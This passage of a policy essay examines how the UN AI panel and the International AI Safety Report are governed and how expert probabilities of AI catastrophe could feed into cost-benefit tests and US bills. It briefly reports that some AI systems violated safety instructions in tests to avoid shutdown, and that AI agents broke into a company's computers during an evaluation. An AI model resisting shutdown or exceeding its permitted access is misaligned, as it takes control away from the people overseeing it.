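Wagner would instead require agencies to identify which parts of a decision are science and which are policy, and have courts check whether they had done so accurately. EPA would then have to say whether it wants to drop the formaldehyde cancer value because of the evidence or because it is willing to accept more risk. But judges would need scientific help to check the answer, and Wagner's later doubts about their competence apply to her proposal too.

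## What AI assessment panels publish and who can change it

Two international groups of experts now assess the risks of AI, and no government can block a sentence in either group's reports. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members and must report once a year. The other group writes the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

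The table draws mainly on the UN General Assembly resolution that set up the panel (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025) and on Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes a list, which the General Assembly appoints | 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominate an adviser; a separate team writes |
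| Who pays | The UN, three governments and a foundation | Britain and a Canadian research institute supply the staff |
| Who comments on drafts | Outside experts, informally | Advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups |
| Who has the last word | The members | The writers, with Bengio ultimately responsible |
| Can a government block a sentence? | No | No |

### Members and money

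Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the UN panel's members after a public call. There were more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The resolution allowed at most two members from the same country or employer, and no UN staff. The United States and China have two members each.

Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution doesn't disqualify anyone for having one. Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, questioned whether the panel could stay free of the industry's influence.

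Four members can hardly dictate the findings of a 40-member panel, but AI developers have more control over the evidence. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. In the ethylene oxide dispute, by contrast, a federal institute had studied the workers, so companies could attack the data but could not withhold them.

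The resolution invited voluntary contributions from companies as well as governments and foundations, provided that the UN makes them public. The donors listed in July were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel's secretariat wrote that the members could not have done their work without these donors, so losing one could hamper the panel. Nine of the Safety Report's 14 secretariat staff came from the British government's AI Security Institute and the other five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Britain could withdraw its staff but has no right to rewrite the text.

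The two bodies are not independent. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel repeatedly cites it as evidence. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Comments on a draft

The UN resolution gives governments no right to see a draft. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views. They met delegates on June 19, 2026, twelve days before they published the preliminary report. Guterres said at the launch that governments were receiving the report that morning, according to the UN transcript.

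Governments had argued over this independence while negotiating the resolution. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Both sides wanted to keep the large technology companies at a distance. They could not agree on detailed operating rules, so the resolution has no rule for how members should settle a dispute over a sentence. Britain urged the members to agree on procedures themselves and publish them.

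At the launch, Bengio defended the separation by pointing to political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with what people want. The separation also lets the panel work faster. Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half, whereas an IPCC round takes up to seven years. But because governments haven't approved any of the findings, they can disown them more easily.

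Without delegations present, the members negotiate among themselves. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also described it as the minimum that all the members agreed on, although according to the report's disclaimer there was only a broad consensus and no member is expected to endorse every point. If her account is right, the panel may understate the danger even without outside pressure, much as Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists do.

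The Safety Report's writers consult more widely. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the nominated advisers, some of whom work for public bodies. Australia's, for example, came from the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also reviewed the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate".

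AI companies can comment on an assessment of their own products before the public sees it. They may correct mistakes about systems that outsiders cannot inspect, or try to soften a finding. Researchers would need the comments and the successive drafts to tell which happened. Crippa and Bayer had both for the IPCC.

### Catastrophe without a probability

In its preliminary report of July 1, 2026, the UN panel warned that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The two main routes it described were that people with little expertise could use AI to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and that humans could lose control of highly autonomous systems. The panel found no reliable method of keeping control of such systems, and noted that some had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to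 avoid being shut down. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the panel considered the actual risk of a deliberate pandemic poorly understood.

The panel's first thematic brief, in September, examined an incident in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the incident, but that does not guarantee they can control more capable agents, according to the announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel did not predict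 a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

The Safety Report is more restrained. Bengio and colleagues wrote that some risks are already causing harm and that others are less certain but could be severe. They reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

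The preliminary report, the announcement of the September brief, and the overview at the front of the Safety Report contain no numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Bengio came closest to judging the likelihood when he said, in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement is consistent with a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

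Bengio's remarks at the launch suggest why the panel prefers scenarios. He said that progress could stall within a month, continue at its present exponential pace, or accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on AI. He called himself agnostic about how soon that acceleration might come and advised governments to choose policies that would work in every plausible case. This is sensible advice when such policies are cheap, but if preparing for the worst case is expensive, a government also needs some idea of how likely that case is. Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments wanted the Safety Report so that institutions could respond to risks in proportion to "their severity and likelihood".

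Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the missing probability of AI catastrophe, because the UN panel published expert forecasts on another very uncertain question. It noted that estimates of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten or more, but still reported the median from a large survey, in which economists expected US productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 percent if AI advances quickly. Experts have also given probabilities of AI catastrophe, and the panel, whose task is to summarize existing research, could report their range without endorsing any of them. The 2026 Safety Report also presents forecasts and scenarios, drawing on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, so neither body avoids forecasting altogether.

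A probability from the UN panel would also leave out part of the danger. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its work does not cover autonomous weapons or military uses of chemical and biological technology. This limit would affect the panel's estimate, as the definition of the question did at Yucca Mountain. States tightened the limit during the negotiations. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. By July, the draft applied the restriction to the panel's own activities, and the final text kept it.

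### Legal force

Neither report has legal consequences today. The General Assembly asked its panel for findings that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel presents them at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. The resolution does not oblige any state to act on them. The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Officials can use both reports as references, which is the weakest of the four ways a number can be linked to a decision.

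The closest thing to a regulatory cutoff for AI is a risk threshold that a company sets for itself. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside check. At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The co-chairs answered that making recommendations was not their job, and Bengio added that it would politicize the panel's work.

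Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that scientists remain free to campaign as individuals, and that the Global Dialogue exists to handle the politics. This division protects the panel's neutrality only if outsiders see the two bodies as separate, and the United States has objected to both.

On November 23, 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could treat the panel's reports as background reading, or it could tie a duty to them, for example by requiring stricter controls once the panel found that AI agents could evade existing ones. A single sentence in a report would then matter far more to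 a developer or a government than it does now. National AI laws could have the same effect.

### Pressure so far

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel without a vote. In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the list of members and voted against it. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. In remarks the Inquirer quoted, the United States complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and refused to cede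 authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The US objection did not change anyone's membership. An EPA Administrator can dismiss a whole advisory committee by email, but the United States has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. It does seem to have distanced itself from the Safety Report, since the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition include China but not the United States. The list alone doesn't show why.

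Ukraine made a narrower complaint about Russia's nominee. Its representative said that the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Delegates voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding support from the other 39. A single vote on the whole list prevents governments from rejecting individual experts they dislike, but it also protects a candidate who has a real conflict.

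Other governments tried to influence the agenda. China wanted the panel to make capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI expertise and infrastructure) a "core issue". The preliminary report gives the subject considerable space, but the resolution had already stressed it, so China's request may have made no difference.

There appears to be no public evidence that a government or company has had a finding removed from either report, or has tried to. Low stakes could explain this, since a company loses nothing directly when a report without legal force describes its models as hard to control. But there was also little time to put pressure on the UN panel, which published its first report less than five months after its members took office. The panel has no formal government review either, so any pressure would probably be private and leave no record like the IPCC's thousands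 of written comments.

The US objection also doesn't fit a simple low-stakes explanation, because it came before the panel had published anything. The United States was worried about what the UN might later regulate, much as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable was about how its reports would later be used.

Governments will soon be able to put more pressure on the panel than they can by commenting on a draft. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Guterres's deadline for a global framework falls two months later. If the framework gives the panel's findings legal weight, governments could be negotiating that weight and the panel's survival at the same time. If pressure rose after such a change, that would be better evidence that legal force attracts pressure than the current lack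 of pressure is.

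## An AI catastrophe probability inside a cost-benefit analysis

Neither of the international groups that assess AI gives a probability of catastrophe, but researchers have been collecting such estimates from experts for several years. A US agency could use one of these estimates in the cost-benefit analysis of a safety rule. Whether the rule passed could then depend on which one the agency chose, because researchers asked different people about very different events.

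### What experts have estimated

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people today. Respondents considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

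Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much looser definition. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. Late in 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three anonymous rounds. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

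| Who answered | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people | To 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| Same | Same | To 2050 | 1% or 5% |
| Same | Same | To 2100 | 2% or 10% |
| Average expert, Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, by the looser definition | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5%, or about 12% with cost-effective safeguards |
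| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% |

Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These figures cannot be added together, because the risks overlap and the researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur. The researchers also warned that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

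Experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put it at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

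### Where the example breaks even

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI safety rule costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the yearly risk of an event that would kill a million people. If analysts value each death avoided at $13 million, the event would do $13 trillion of harm. The break-even probability is then:

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $13 trillion) ≈ 0.77% a year, or about 1 in 130

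If the event would instead kill 340 million people, roughly the US population, the break-even probability falls to about 0.0023 percent a year, or 1 in 44,000.

| Deaths in the event | Harm at $13 million a death | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $650 million | None, because the rule costs more than the whole harm |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 0.77% |
| 34 million | $442 trillion | 0.023% |
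| 340 million | $4,420 trillion | 0.0023% |

In every case in the table where the rule can break even, each American pays about $29 a year to lower his or her chance of being killed by AI that year by 2.3 in a million. A rare event that kills everyone can pose the same risk to one person as a likelier event that kills a few people, so an analyst needs a probability and a death toll for the same event.

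An analyst can easily pair a published probability with the wrong size of loss. A 21.5 percent chance over five years is about 4.7 percent a year if the chance stays constant, or six times the break-even for an event that kills a million people. But that estimate also covers financial losses of $100 billion, equivalent to about 7,700 deaths at $13 million a death. If the experts had only losses of that size in mind, one would have to be certain to happen every year for the rule to break even. The rule passes if events that kill a million people account for at least about a sixth of the 21.5 percent. The researchers did not ask for that share, so a company and a campaigner could each assume whatever share suited them.

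The result is more stable for the larger catastrophe, which would kill a tenth of humanity. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, about 34 million of them would die, and the rule would break even at 0.023 percent a year. Under rapid progress, the median expert's forecasts in the 2026 survey are equivalent to 0.14 to 0.22 percent a year, six to ten times the break-even rate. Under slow progress, they range from 0.018 to 0.041 percent, which includes the break-even rate. Counting deaths in other countries would lower the break-even rate to about 0.001 percent, well below all of these forecasts. The choice between counting domestic and worldwide harm could therefore decide the result, as with the social cost of carbon.

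A few estimates are still below the break-even probability. The researcher Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent, or roughly 0.001 percent a year. The skeptics' 0.12 percent by 2100 is about 0.0016 percent a year, slightly below the break-even for an event that kills every American, when only American deaths are counted. The concerned group's 20 percent, also converted to an annual rate, is more than 100 times that break-even.

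Where nearly all the estimates exceed the break-even probability, opponents of the rule would do better to question its effectiveness. If the rule removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, every break-even probability in the table would be ten times higher. No accident data could establish which fraction is right. Saeri and colleagues found that experts expected cost-effective safeguards to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by almost half, but the question did not specify the safeguards, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

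Critics can also dispute the value placed on the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values human extinction either at $50,000 a life, a figure taken from the legal scholar Richard Posner, or at the total wealth of the world, $487 trillion. At $50,000 a life, a million deaths would come to $50 billion, and the rule would fail the cost-benefit test even if the event were certain. World wealth is about a ninth of the harm in the table's last row, so using it as the value of extinction would raise the break-even probability ninefold, to about 0.02 percent.

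Economic models that include the whole future of humanity can justify far more spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what an ideal government would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, the probability of which is nicknamed "p(doom)". Even at a risk of about 1 percent, in line with the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, the government would give up at least a tenth of consumption every year. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a low probability of catastrophe is not enough by itself to rule out regulation.

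### Bills that weigh catastrophic risk

No US or EU law appears to tie a legal duty to a numerical probability of AI catastrophe. In the United States, such a number would most likely enter rulemaking through the presidential order that requires cost-benefit analysis of expensive rules. A bill now in Congress would lead to such rules and contains its own cost-benefit test.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for AI developers' safety plans. Independent evaluators would also judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. *The Great American AI Act* (2026),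 a discussion draft from June, contained the same test.

The test sets no fixed limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and the acceptable level depends as much on the benefits as on the harm. Suppose a hypothetical model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and could cause an event that kills a million people. At the values used above, the benefits outweigh the risk if the annual probability of that event is below about 0.4 percent. If the developer persuades the evaluator that the benefits are $200 billion a year, the limit rises to about 1.5 percent.

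The probability would also concern a single model, so the evaluator could not take it from a survey about AI in general and would have to judge how much that model, with its safeguards, adds to the danger. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that each of the largest developers would choose its own licensed evaluator, which would report to the developer and the government at the same time every six months. To get a license, an evaluator would have to show its independence from the AI industry. The Commerce official could consult expert panels on specific catastrophic risks before granting or withdrawing licenses, and these panels would be the closest thing in the bill to a scientific assessment panel.

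The bill's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the surveys' definitions. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control. Readers can therefore infer very little about the chance of a million deaths from a probability estimate for this kind of catastrophe.

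The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes a separate emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

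Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a rival draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October. The Commerce Department would first have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

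These thresholds resemble those in California law, which Anthropic (2026) had recommended as a model in June. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) complained that the proposal let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Others objected more to the burden of proof and to the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

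An imminence test can give the opposite answer to a cost-benefit test. A 1 percent yearly chance of an event that kills a million people would justify the $10 billion rule, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent. A model that was about to injure 51 people would meet the threshold, although preventing those injuries would be worth far less than $10 billion by the usual values. The argument in court would be more about how soon the harm could happen and how directly the model would cause it than about a yearly probability. Each side could hire experts on those questions, and a judge would have to choose between them.

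The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a text the public had not seen. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those risks, it would leave out a loss of control over AI that involved neither.

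In Europe, some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected the first restriction on a new model to come from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August. It lets the European Commission require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. The act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it generally uses the computing power spent on training to identify the models that could pose the largest risks. Which models the FRONTIER Act covers also depends on computing power.

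*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends this approach as a stand-in until governments can evaluate AI risks well. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but a company cannot change the figure by finding a more optimistic expert. The paper accepts that rules restricting how companies deploy models would need careful cost-benefit analysis. Registration burdens a developer so little that the case for requiring it hardly depends on the probability of catastrophe.

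### Where pressure could enter

The companies that would pay for the $10 billion rule could gain a lot from a lower estimate. If contesting the estimate gave them a one in four chance of defeating the rule, the challenge would be worth $2.5 billion a year to them. By comparison, EPA expected its proposed changes to the sterilizer rule to save about $43 million a year. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so they could easily coordinate a challenge and share its cost.

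The choice of experts would be an obvious target for pressure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts on a wide range of AI questions, and the experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for the other half. In the Yucca Mountain volcanic hazard assessment, disagreement accounted for only about a third. If forecasts of AI catastrophe follow the general pattern for AI questions, replacing a few panel members could change the result more than it would have at Yucca Mountain.

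Many of the people who know the most about advanced AI work for its developers or hope to. A panel that excluded them would lose much of its expertise, as EPA's panels did under the ban on grant holders. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that some of their experts may hold positions in organizations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They collected the answers anonymously and reported only totals and averages. This protects experts whose answers might anger their employers, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether people with a stake in AI answered differently. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

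AI has no accident record that limits what an expert can plausibly claim. Five years without an AI event that killed a million people would rule out only a yearly chance above about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a yearly chance above 0.77 percent would take nearly 400 years, and that assumes the danger stays constant while the technology changes. Reactor analysts can at least measure how often pumps fail. AI researchers can test models for dangerous abilities, but they have no comparable failure rates for the later steps of a catastrophe, such as how often people would fail to notice and stop it.

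The estimate also depends on what governments do, which can lead to a circular argument. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert puts the yearly chance of the million-death event at 1 percent without new controls and 0.5 percent with them, and is 80 percent sure that governments will adopt them. If someone simply asks her for the probability, she should answer:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.6%

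Her estimate is below the break-even of 0.77 percent, so an agency that used it would reject a rule that is one of the controls she assumed would be in place. Her arithmetic and the agency's are both correct, but the agency should have asked for the probability without those controls. That probability is 1 percent, at which the rule would pass.

This problem affects real forecasts too. Some respondents told the Forecasting Research Institute that smaller disasters would probably lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An agency should therefore ask for the risk both with and without the rule it is considering. Saeri and colleagues did something similar by asking about a future with no additional safeguards and another with cost-effective ones. Companies could still argue over what the future without the rule should include. If it includes all the voluntary measures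 they say they will take, the rule appears to achieve less.

As with the social cost of carbon, an administration could also lower the estimated benefits by choosing a higher discount rate, without asking the experts to change anything. Preventing a catastrophe fifty years from now would count for about eleven times as much at a 2 percent rate as at 7 percent.

### Pressure for a higher number

Campaigners who want a pause in AI development would have a reason to push the estimate up, because a pause would cost far more than most safety rules. If a pause cost $500 billion a year and halved the risk of an event that kills a million people while it lasted, it would break even at a yearly probability of 7.7 percent, ten times the figure for the $10 billion rule. An estimate of 1 percent would support the rule but not the pause.

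Campaigners could get a more alarming figure without changing any expert's mind. They could use the estimate that assumes no new safeguards, a definition of catastrophe that includes financial losses, or a longer period. A 10 percent chance by 2100 sounds much worse than about 1 in 700 a year, although the two are equivalent if the annual chance stays constant.

A round number can also become a cutoff. Saeri and colleagues wrote that many risk management systems would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. They had chosen 10 percent only as a convenient level for comparing the 24 risks. If a law adopted that threshold, the wording of the definition would matter far more to both sides, because they had found that small changes to it could move a risk across the threshold.

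Some developers might also welcome a higher estimate if it led to rules that smaller rivals could not afford. The FRONTIER Act limits this advantage by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Companies could still disagree about the estimate, so they may not all push it in the same direction.

### Reasons to expect less pressure

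Governments may act on security grounds without calculating a probability. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government cited national security and acted by letter rather than through a regulation with a published cost-benefit analysis.

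If governments routinely regulated AI through letters about individual models, companies would have more reason to lobby security officials than to dispute a survey of experts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave even odds that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds. But such letters are a clumsy way to impose lasting requirements on a whole industry, and a permanent rule would probably still need an estimate of its benefits.

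Some AI companies also say publicly that the danger is serious. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* predicted that the risk of catastrophic harm would increase and asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The industry would find it awkward to call experts alarmist when its own leaders expect more powerful AI than most experts do.

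This makes companies less likely to campaign publicly against a high estimate, but they still have an incentive to contest how a law uses one. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, recognizes catastrophic risk but would require the government to prove in court that the risk was imminent. A company can believe that AI is dangerous in general and still think that its own model is safe or that a particular rule would achieve too little.

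Other critics would reject this use of expected values. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against" regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would delay very large benefits. The paper contrasts his view with the precautionary approach of Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations. Where a catastrophe is possible, Sunstein would have regulators look for the cheapest way to reach a safety goal, without first comparing the goal's costs and benefits. The decision would then depend much less on the probability, although somebody would still have to decide how ambitious the goal should be.

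An agency that refuses to publish a probability still implicitly relies on one if it decides by weighing expected benefits against costs. If it accepts the example's other assumptions, adopting the $10 billion rule means it puts the yearly chance of a million deaths at 0.77 percent or more, and rejecting the rule means it puts the chance lower. Companies and campaigners would still try to influence that judgment, but outsiders could not see what it was or what evidence supported it.

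### Four ways to present the figure

An agency that decides to use expert estimates could present them in several ways. Each gives outsiders a different way to change the result.

| Form | Easiest way to change the result | Who would face the most pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | Change the experts or the way of averaging | The organizers who choose them |
| Range | Persuade officials to rely on one end | Officials, after publication |
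| Named individual judgments | Discredit, reward or punish particular experts | The experts |
| Break-even test | Change the assumed cost, harm or effectiveness | The agency's analysts |

A single estimate would probably attract the most pressure, because it hides the disagreement and gives both sides one number to try to change. The averaging method alone can change that number greatly. The estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration have an arithmetic mean of about 10 percent and a geometric mean of about 1.5 percent. The experts' reasoning does not determine which mean is right. An agency could reduce the temptation to pick a method for its result by choosing the method before seeing the estimates.

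Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but a range from 0.12 to 20 percent would let officials reach almost any conclusion about the million-death event. Pressure would then move from the experts to the officials who decide which part of the range to use. A party could also try to widen the range by nominating one expert with an extreme view. Publishing how many experts gave each answer would show that such a view was unusual.

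Naming the experts behind each judgment would make conflicts of interest easier to check. It would also expose them more than it did at Yucca Mountain, because AI researchers often move between companies, universities and government. Someone who publicly gave a high estimate might worry about a future job at a developer, and someone who gave a low one might worry about a grant from a safety foundation. Even if the panel left out the names and stated only whether each expert had worked for an AI company, colleagues in a small field might guess who wrote what.

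The White House budget office has long suggested using break-even tests, like the one for filtered reactor vents, when benefits are hard to quantify. For an event that kills 340 million people, most published estimates of the probability are so far above the break-even point that halving them would not change the result. Companies would therefore have little reason to attack the experts and more reason to argue that the rule would not work or to exaggerate its cost, especially since regulators often depend on companies for cost figures.

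For the million-death event, the break-even probability falls in the middle of the plausible estimates, so a break-even test would protect the experts much less. It would work like a regulatory cutoff, and an expert who knew the threshold could choose a figure just above or below it. The agency could make this harder by collecting the estimates, with the reasons for them, before it announced the rule's cost.
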